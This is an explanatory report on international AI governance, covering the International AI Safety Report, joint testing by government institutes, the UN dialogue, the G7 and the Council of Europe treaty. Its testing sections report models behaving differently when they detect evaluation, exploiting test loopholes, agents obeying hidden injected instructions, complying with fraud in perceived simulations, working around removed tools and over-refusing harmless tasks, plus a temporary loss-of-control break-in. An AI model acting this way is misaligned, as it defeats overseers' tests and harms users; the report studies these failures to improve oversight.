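The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, although most of the leading developers are American. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues explain that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so Congress could replace it with a stronger or weaker law.

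Japan has passed a law to promote AI and issued guidelines for businesses. Neither is directly equivalent to California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework.

In August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit, China began requiring assessments of public AI services before their release. It has not required developers to publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, but in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made a domestic pledge to test their models before release and throughout their use. A later survey of thirteen Chinese developers found that only three had published the results of their risk tests. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make safety frameworks compulsory, and argue that the frameworks would fit into the country's existing emergency preparedness system.

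## Shared scientific reports and joint testing

To set a risk threshold or enforce a safety law, a government needs to know what the newest models can do and how well their safeguards work. Companies know far more about this than governments do. The early summits led to two lasting projects that could narrow the gap. The International AI Safety Report summarises the research, and a network of government institutes develops methods for testing models.

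### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley wanted a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Each country that had attended the summit, and the UN, could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio, as chair, chose the writers and had the final say on the report's scope and wording. He had to seek agreement among the panel but could go ahead without it. A member who still objected to the near-final text could have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

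A government can therefore influence the report by nominating someone persuasive, but it cannot delete a sentence. The rules also require the report to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations.

The second edition appeared in February 2026 under much the same arrangement. Bengio and colleagues say the writing team of more than 30 people jointly had "full discretion" over the content. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed drafts, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

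Governments have nominated people with very different jobs to the panel advising Bengio and colleagues. In July 2025 its members included Canada's chief science adviser, Sony's chief technology officer (for Japan) and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. India's nominee was Balaraman Ravindran, a professor who later chaired a working group for the New Delhi summit. Officials can take the findings directly to a minister, but are usually less free than professors to contradict ministers.

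Britain also provides the secretariat and has agreed to continue until the participating countries find a long-term international host for the report, according to the UK government (2025). Until then, the project depends heavily on the British government's continued support.

### What the 2026 edition concluded

Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI agents, which act on their own, make ordinary errors more dangerous because people have less chance to step in before harm occurs. Existing techniques had made failures less common, but not rare enough for many high-stakes uses. They thought current systems could not yet cause a loss of control with "no clear path to regaining control", though the relevant abilities were improving.

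The report used evidence published before December 2025. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face does not strictly contradict the report's judgement, since the loss of control was temporary, but it might have surprised a minister who had read only that sentence in February.

The report describes a gap between how models perform in tests before release and how useful or dangerous they turn out to be. One reason is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model might refuse to write a fraudulent email during a test and then write one for a customer. Models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, so a good score does not always show that a model did what the testers intended.

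Safeguards had improved but remained unreliable. Users found it harder to trick models into giving dangerous answers, but could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The report notes that several layers of safeguards work better than one, but the rules don't allow it to give much more direct advice than that.

The ban on recommendations makes it easier for governments with very different policies to support the report. But it also leaves readers with the hardest step, deciding what to do about the findings. A minister learns that tests before release are unreliable, but not whether to require more of them, pay for better ones or delay releases until better ones exist. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 edition, that the pace of progress "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He did not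 expect the New Delhi summit to produce a treaty.

### Which governments backed it

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN had nominees on the panel for the 2026 edition. The countries included China and all four that have hosted a summit, but not the United States. The United States had commented on earlier drafts, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether it disliked the findings or was simply withdrawing from international projects. About two weeks later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk.

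A government that supports the report also commits to very little. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

### The UN panel and the climate panel

The UN has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of the two bodies promised in the Paris Statement. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in early 2026, over American objections. They presented their first report in Geneva in July after three months of work, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

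Bengio co-chairs this panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In the Global Issues interview *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), he said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa spoke mainly about false information and its effects on democracy. The two reports partly divide the subject. The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only risks at the frontier of AI, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered.

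The older model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write its long reports, and government delegates then approve a short summary line by line and by consensus, although the scientists can reject wording that contradicts the full report. The UK government said the IPCC's practice had helped inspire the principles of the AI safety report. It borrowed the IPCC's standards for handling evidence but left out government approval.

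| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints them | The IPCC's elected scientists choose authors, mostly from government nominations |
| Who decides the wording | The chair and writers | The 40 experts | Scientists for the full report; governments and scientists together for the summary |
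| Time needed | About a year, with shorter updates | Three months for the first report | Five to seven years for a full set of reports |
| Policy recommendations | None | None, though the findings should be relevant to policy | None, though the findings should be relevant to policy |

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 AI safety report that developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download, once they have released them. If a government whose companies publish such models wanted that sentence removed, its options would depend on the procedure. Under the report's own procedure, its nominee could argue with the writers and, if that failed, ask for a footnote. On the UN panel, the government would have no formal say over the wording. At the IPCC, its delegates could hold up the summary until everyone agreed on the wording.

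The IPCC's procedure can remove content, much as the need for consensus does at a summit. In 2014, for example, governments removed graphs of emissions by country income group from a summary, although the material stayed in the full report. But a government that has approved a summary line by line finds it very hard to dispute the science later. Neither AI report has comparable political weight. The governments that signed the Paris Statement, for example, ignored the AI safety report.

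The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI, because a summary that took governments five years to approve would describe models that nobody used any more. Even a yearly report proved too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were publishing a shorter update between editions for this reason.

Before the UN had settled its panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the report by a two-thirds vote on each change. The council would aim for consensus on the final text, but two-thirds could approve it if necessary. No single member could block a sentence, and the vote would give the report more political support than a chair's decision does. But a two-thirds majority could still remove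 an accurate finding that embarrassed its members.

Bengio's role in both projects helps prevent duplication, but criticism of him could damage both. The rule against recommendations applies to the report, not to its chair, but a government that opposes his call for licensing frontier AI may not separate his views from the report's.

### The institutes and their network

The United States launched the testing network in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after leaders in Seoul called for national AI safety institutes to work together. By July 2026 it had ten members, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list did not include China, India or Switzerland, the next summit host.

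In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex pointed out the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

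The two leading members had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. In May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, also dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations. FedScoop described this as part of a "trend away from safety", although one of the consortium's six new task groups covers chemical and biological security.

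After the network changed its name, its members mostly continued the work they had been doing since their first joint exercise, which was developing test methods. The new name may have made it easier for the American government to stay. The government's centre wrote in February 2026 that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and for high-quality measurement (NIST, 2026). But a network for measurement has less reason than a network for safety to recommend what should be done about alarming results.

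### How the institutes run a joint test

In a joint test, several institutes give the same tasks to the same models and compare the results. They first agree on the risks to study and choose or write tasks. Then they translate the tasks, run the models on shared software and grade what the models did. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, they look for the cause, which might be a translation, a software setting or a stricter grader.

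The network had completed three exercises by July 2025. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, summarises the first two. In the first, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on mathematics, reading and questions in several languages, and found that they needed more consistent methods. In the second, they tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) records that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led that work. The participants found that grading was partly subjective, translations were imperfect and automatic grading had limits. They met the same three problems when they tested agents.

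### The joint exercise on agents

The third exercise was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by nine of the ten members. It does not list the United States as a participant, although one of the tests used American software. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

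For fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each agent could use simulated tools, such as a program that pretended to send money. The tasks tested three situations:

| Situation | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | The agent refuses |
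| A harmless task exposes the agent to a hidden malicious instruction | A file contains an order to send private data to a stranger | The agent ignores or refuses the hidden order |
| A harmless task is unclear or carries a hidden risk | One of the tweets that the user wants to post contains a password | The agent leaves out the password or asks the user what to do |

The institutes tested two unnamed models. Model A was larger and available only through its developer, while Model B was smaller and downloadable. Two other models graded the agents' actions, and people graded them separately.

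Human graders judged that Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. Across languages, Model A's score ranged from 33% to 57% and Model B's from 14% to 35%. The best results in the previous exercise, which tested chatbots, reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues think the drop may mean that agents are harder to make safe, but caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

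Not all of Model A's failures in the other 54% involved harm. On harmless tasks, graders also failed agents that refused to help or could not use their tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of these tasks. The pass rate therefore combines safety with competence, so an agent could score low because it is dangerous or because it fails at harmless tasks.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. On tasks about sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in that language. If so, it will become more dangerous as its Farsi improves, unless its developer also strengthens its safeguards.

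English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, at about 40%, but no language was consistently safer. Model A did better in English than in French, while Model B did better in French. Some of these differences may come from the tests themselves. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, so the tool failed.

### Problems with the graders and the tests

Using AI models as graders would make large tests much cheaper, but the ratings from the two used in this exercise often differed from people's. One grader's ratings differed in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. In one task the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both graders classified the request as harmless. In another, a grader recorded an "outright refusal" even though its own notes described the agent beginning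 a harmful task. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, though in Mandarin they were stricter.

People also disagreed with each other. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins. If experts can't agree on what counts as safe behaviour, a government will struggle to base a threshold on it.

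Some agents noticed that their surroundings were artificial. One agreed to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to employ "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The institutes counted at least seven such cases in English. This is a small example of the problem Bengio and colleagues describe, because nobody knows whether the agent would have refused a request it believed was real.

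The tests of cyberattack skills produced the most useful lessons about measurement. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two downloadable models, E and F, on 79 fairly easy hacking puzzles from InterCode and 40 professional-level ones from Cybench. Each model tried each puzzle ten times.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Success on InterCode | 68% | 57% |
| Success on Cybench | 11% | 8% |
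| Failed Cybench attempts that reached the limit on text the model could process | 81% | 19% |
| Failed attempts with signs of a fault in the test environment | 13% | 40% |

The choice of puzzles affected the scores far more than the choice of model, so a usable threshold has to specify the test. If a government required extra safeguards for any model that solved half of a set of hacking puzzles, both models would meet the threshold on InterCode and fall far below it on Cybench.

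Repeating the tests also mattered, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and a single attempt could easily have misled the testers. About five attempts removed most of the avoidable uncertainty. The fraud and leak tests were run only once for each model and language, which is another reason not to read too much into small differences between languages.

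Faults in the test environment probably made the models look weaker than they were. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another, an agent needed an internet file that it could not reach from inside the test. A government that relied on these scores might underestimate a dangerous model.

The institutes also removed some of the agents' tools to see how the agents would perform without them. The agents often found simple workarounds, such as using one programming tool to run commands meant for another. This was not an escape, because the testers had left the underlying software installed. It still matters to companies, because removing an agent's access to a tool may not remove its ability to do the same thing.

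The institutes recommend trying out settings on a few tasks first, giving agents enough text and time, and checking that every task is possible. This advice is useful, but the report is inconsistent about which model did worse when the testers made its answers more random. It is Model E in the detailed results and Model F in the summary.

### From test results to decisions

The participants said from the start that they were studying methods, not judging products. They named the models in the first two exercises but not in the third, so neither a bank choosing an agent nor a regulator could use the third exercise's results. In July 2026 the Canadian institute argued for sharing as much as possible about tests while withholding dangerous details, according to the UK AISI. Naming a model reveals little that is dangerous, but withholding the names may have made it easier for members to cooperate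 without seeming to rank companies.

The network has turned some of its lessons into a first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which was ready in July 2026. It advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, running them and comparing the results. Members planned to focus particularly on agents next, a year after the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results of the exercise on agents. According to NIST, part of the consensus behind the guidance reflected work that the American centre was already doing, so the network may have spread existing methods more than it invented new ones.

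There is no known case in which a joint exercise changed a company's release or a government's decision. Tests by individual institutes have had more effect. In September 2025 OpenAI said the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use a computer for its customers. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic said that a weakness found by government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness.

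These tests made products safer, but the companies had invited the testers and decided what to do about the findings, and ChatGPT Agent was already on the market. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies, not only Anthropic, added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 after pre-release tests. That is better evidence for testing in general than for the institutes, since companies do much of this testing themselves.

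The AI safety report's best-documented effect is its use by legislators working on California's SB 53. Other effects are probably hard to trace because the report makes no recommendations, so a minister who acts on it has to find a policy elsewhere.

According to the UK AISI, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to make tests more useful by first establishing which decision a test will inform, who will make it and what result would change it. Governments have not done this for the joint exercises. They could agree, for example, that if two institutes found the same serious flaw in a new agent, the developer would have to explain publicly how it had fixed the flaw before release.

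### What the institutes cannot do

The British and American institutes rely largely on companies for access to unreleased models. A company can refuse, offer only a few days or withhold the version without safeguards, which testers need to measure a model's full abilities. Neither institute can stop a release. The EU's AI Office has more power, because under the AI Act the European Commission can demand access to a model and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. But these powers come from EU law, and the other nine members do not gain them by belonging to the network.

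The network also leaves out China, one of the two leading AI powers. Members can download and test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only after release. The 2026 scientific report had China's backing but lost that of the United States, the other leading power and a member of the network.

Some Chinese researchers want closer cooperation on testing. Zeng Yi, China's nominee to the safety report's panel in 2025, co-led the World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries. Qiao and colleagues found that most of these countries were better prepared in their institutions than in their ability to test models or check compliance. They called for countries to coordinate safety tests so that results can be compared and reviewed by others, and to track whether developers keep their promises. The network's guidance could help make tests comparable, and China could use it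 without joining. Checking developers' promises would require access to their models, which neither Chinese nor American companies are required to give the network.

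## Other forums for AI: the UN, the G7, the Council of Europe and China's initiatives

Governments also negotiate about AI outside the summit series. In June and July 2026, AI was on the agenda at three meetings within about five weeks: the G7 in France, the UN in Geneva and a meeting hosted by China in Shanghai. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty legally binds the countries that ratify it. Unlike the summits, some of these forums have permanent staff or a fixed membership.

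### The UN's yearly dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. All 193 member states can take part, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. They meet once a year for up to two days to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Topics include safe AI systems, human oversight, open-source models and the shortage of computing power in poorer countries.

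The resolution excludes military uses of AI. Negotiators wrote this exclusion explicitly into the third revision in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. Governments don't adopt the summary, so none of them can veto a sentence in it, but none can later be held to it either.

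The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is almost twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended.

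The organisers had spent six months collecting over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first. This may partly explain why the New Delhi declaration, which governments wrote, has much more about access than about danger.

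According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; developers and governments must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

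Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the session's four themes but is not one of the four areas of convergence. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The four areas include none of these bans.

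The participants could not have adopted such a ban anyway. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that the UN lacks the authority to turn the discussions into enforceable commitments. They also found that delegates said little about domestic surveillance, which the military exclusion doesn't cover.

The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments will have to agree on these, so drafting by consensus is likely to be difficult again. The result will feed into a wider UN review of digital cooperation during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the Dialogue continues.

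Participants in Geneva also discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says this could not bind the United States or China but could be useful among other countries. Costa Rica made a modest but specific proposal for a minimum level of compatibility between national systems by 2027. That could include shared terms, comparable risk categories, and incident reports that officials in different countries can exchange.

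### The G7's code and the OECD questionnaire

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit.

The G7's code of conduct lists eleven voluntary actions for AI developers, including looking for risks before and after release, publishing their systems' abilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, protecting their models from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code doesn't require companies to set thresholds at which they would stop developing a model.

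At first nobody collected evidence on whether companies followed the code. At the G7's request, the OECD launched a public questionnaire in February 2025 to monitor this. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the seven areas it covers: identifying risks, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and wider human interests. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages organisations to update them every year, but does not certify them.

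The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers only 20 organisations, perhaps because the others reported too late. The 20 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions. The OECD (2025) found that many described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

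A bank choosing an AI supplier could use these reports to compare how two developers test their models, but not to judge whether the tests were any good or whether the developers acted on the results. The scheme therefore provides the disclosure that Wang and colleagues recommended after studying the White House pledges, but not the verification.

In May 2026 the OECD released a simpler version, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI, and updated the questions to reflect AI agents. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic, which had reported in the first round, is not on the list, though it can still submit a report at any time.

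The list also includes RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school. Reports from such organisations may describe how people use AI in ordinary workplaces, but they contain little about frontier risks. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how well the scheme covers the most dangerous models.

### The G7 meeting at Evian

On 12 June 2026, three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals on a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The government cited national security but did not specify the concern, according to the Associated Press's *AI executives gather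 at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

No summit declaration has affected a frontier model as directly as the order did. The order interrupted customers' work in every country where Anthropic sold the models, and allied governments had no say in the decision.

Several of them proposed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected outsiders use advanced American models despite the restrictions. The partners could be countries or companies, according to Internazionale's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). One purpose was defence against cyberattacks, because a government could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in its own systems, while an attacker could use it to break in. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that G7 countries hoped to strengthen their defences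 against rivals such as China.

Such a scheme could also make AI safer if partners had to meet security standards before receiving access. Suppose a German electricity company wanted to use Mythos to check its control software. Someone would have to decide how the company must protect its account, which employees may use it and what happens if a password leaks. The American government would also have to say when it could withdraw access, because a company that loses the model halfway through repairs may be left with a list of flaws and no quick way to fix them.

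The leaders published none of these details. They adopted nine statements at Evian, according to *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026). None is mainly about frontier models, which come up in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). There, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate".

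The leaders also left out the Hiroshima code, although G7 ministers had reaffirmed their support for it less than three weeks earlier, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*. The reporting scheme continued despite the omission because the OECD runs it, an advantage over the Seoul plan for risk thresholds, which had no such organisation behind it.

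Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, takes a more favourable view of Evian. The leaders made fewer digital commitments than in 2025, but Bitter considers them more substantial, citing an agreement on impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing AI models. That agreement probably comes from the only one of the nine statements mainly about digital technology, which concerned children's safety online, so it may be less of an advance in AI testing than it sounds.

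Macron said the leaders had agreed to build a platform for democracies to set common standards for frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. On 20 October, G7 digital ministers met online to discuss AI security. Their chair's statement mentioned a high-level expert group as an option, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (in Japanese). That is much less than the platform Macron had described. Three weeks later, he turned to a different group of governments and companies for the Paris Call.

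### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the only agreement in this section that creates binding duties about how people develop and use AI. The Council of Europe's members negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including Canada, Japan and the United States. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit.

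Countries that join the Council of Europe's AI convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights. They must also provide for transparency, oversight, protection against discrimination and a way for people to complain. They must require risk assessments throughout the life of an AI system and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

For example, if a city used AI to decide who receives housing support, its government would have to ensure that rejected applicants could learn enough about the decision to challenge it. The New Delhi declaration would not give them any basis for a challenge.

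The duties are looser for private companies. Each country must address the risks that companies create, but can either apply the convention's rules to them directly or take other suitable measures. Two countries that join the convention could therefore treat the same AI developer very differently.

The convention also has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exception for testing might apply to an incident like the July break-in, which began during a test and exposed another company's passwords, but a court or government would have to decide whether such a test could interfere with people's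 rights.

Each country that joins the Council of Europe's AI treaty must report on its progress within two years and regularly after that. The members review the treaty's implementation at a Conference of the Parties, but they cannot fine a country that implements it poorly. The treaty sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop developing a model, and it covers frontier risks only as far as they threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

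Ten parties signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty on the first day, 5 September 2024, including the EU, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. Signing only signals an intention to join. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025 none had ratified it. That number may have risen since, and the Council's treaty office publishes the current count.

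The United States signed the treaty under President Joe Biden. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists it among several international efforts that his administration supported and contrasts them with the second Trump administration's approach. American ratification therefore looks very unlikely. The EU intends to apply the treaty through its AI Act, so the Act will matter more in practice for European companies.

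The history of the Council of Europe's convention suggests that making a summit declaration binding might not solve the summits' problems. To win broad support, negotiators accepted exemptions for defence and flexibility on private companies, and countries could still delay by not ratifying. The convention gives members a legal duty to report, which no summit declaration does, but it lets each country decide how to treat much of the frontier AI industry.

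### China's organisation and the American alternative

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, at the next conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to work together on innovation.

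The Shanghai conference was also a trade fair. Before it opened on 17 July 2026, officials announced more than 140 forums and 300 product launches. At the event, China's economic planning agency published a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open systems and security. The collection resembles New Delhi's Global AI Impact Commons.

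An agreement founding an organisation can require members to pay fees and attend meetings without restricting what they do with AI. At a Brookings discussion a few days after the Shanghai conference, participants noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. One view was that the organisation was more an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The speakers were anonymous and the discussion was part of a series run by Western think tanks, so the scepticism is unsurprising. But the United States and its allies have made similarly loose promises about AI.

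China's most useful help to poorer countries may come from its companies. Participants at the Brookings event thought that Chinese developers had done more to spread AI skills by releasing open models than China's diplomats had through formal commitments. According to Xinhua, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel, said in Geneva that developing countries lacked the ability to assess AI systems, audit their safety and set standards, and that open-source models let them adapt AI to local needs. However, a ministry that downloads a model still needs specialists to test it for dangerous abilities.

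In December 2025 the American government launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of computer chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Its declaration is non-binding. Ten new partners joined at a meeting in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement in favour of AI-led growth. The State Department offered funding for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with a pilot at Panama's ports. None of this work is about preventing dangerous behaviour by AI models.

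| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance of AI | Rejects "centralized control and global governance" | Supports it, with the UN as the main forum |
| UN Dialogue | Absent from the launch in 2025; sent a White House adviser to Geneva | Supports it as a forum for all countries |
| Own initiative | Pax Silica, for secure supply chains | World AI Cooperation Organization, for cooperation on innovation |
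| Offer to partners | American chips, models and standards | Help with building AI capacity, and open models |

Katie Strickland, the American adviser who spoke in Geneva, emphasised adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent, which is fair if they mean senior officials. Even this low-level presence matters a little, because the US government had stayed away from the launch.

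Neither the United States nor China quite acts in line with its stated position. The United States objects to global governance, but it organises dozens of countries around its own technology and cut off foreign users through an order to a domestic company. China insists that the UN should lead and criticises exclusive clubs, but it is founding an organisation outside the UN in which it will probably have the most influence. Both seem to object more to forums they cannot steer than to international cooperation itself.

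### Do the forums divide the work?

| Forum | Members | Legal force | Reporting | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | None | Co-chairs' summary of each session | Part of a wider theme on safe AI; no military uses |
| Hiroshima code and OECD scheme | Issued by the G7; open to organisations elsewhere | None | Public questionnaires, which the OECD does not certify | Asks developers to assess risks; sets no thresholds |
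| G7 leaders' meeting at Evian | Seven countries and the EU, with guests | None | None on frontier models | One paragraph, mainly on finance and cybersecurity |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other countries that ratify | Binding once in force | Reports by member governments | Covered only where they threaten rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | Founding agreement; no clear duties on AI safety | No known scheme | Security is one of eight areas in a separate Chinese plan |
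| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | None | No known scheme | Not a subject; concerned with supply chains |

The forums divide some of the work. Only the UN gives nearly every country a chance to speak, only the OECD scheme collects regular reports from companies, and only the Council of Europe has turned principles into a treaty. A small country could use all three by raising a concern at the UN, reading a supplier's report on the OECD website and adopting the treaty's safeguards for its public services.

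But none of the forums has taken on the most difficult work. None of their mandates includes defining when a model is too dangerous, a task the summits left unfinished. None of the forums can inspect a frontier model or order a developer to stop. Neither the UN Dialogue nor the Council of Europe convention covers military AI, so a government that wants rules for it has to look elsewhere.

Having several forums also makes it easier for a government to refuse a rule. China can decline to join a Western declaration and say that it prefers the UN, while the United States can largely ignore the UN and point to its own partnerships. With only one forum, each would have to object to the rule itself or explain why it wanted no rule at all.

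Both powers seem to care more about having influence in a forum than about whether it is weak. The United States kept its distance from the UN Dialogue, which is weak because it cannot adopt a declaration. Even a single forum might not produce stricter rules if it worked by consensus.

A more certain drawback is the time these forums take. In July 2026, a digital ministry could have sent people to the UN Dialogue, two other UN meetings in Geneva, the Shanghai conference and a series of Asia-Pacific meetings that followed. A large country has enough diplomats to attend them all, but a ministry with three AI specialists has to choose, and while those specialists are at conferences they are not testing systems or writing rules at home. The UN's scientific panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instruments, most of them voluntary, according to Chatham House.

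Governments could reduce this burden without closing any forum by agreeing on how to describe an AI incident. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions, and the OECD has a classification that others could use. If the UN, the G7 and China's new organisation accepted the same form, a hospital in Kenya that discovered a dangerous fault in an AI system could report it once, and officials in both Washington and Beijing could read the warning.

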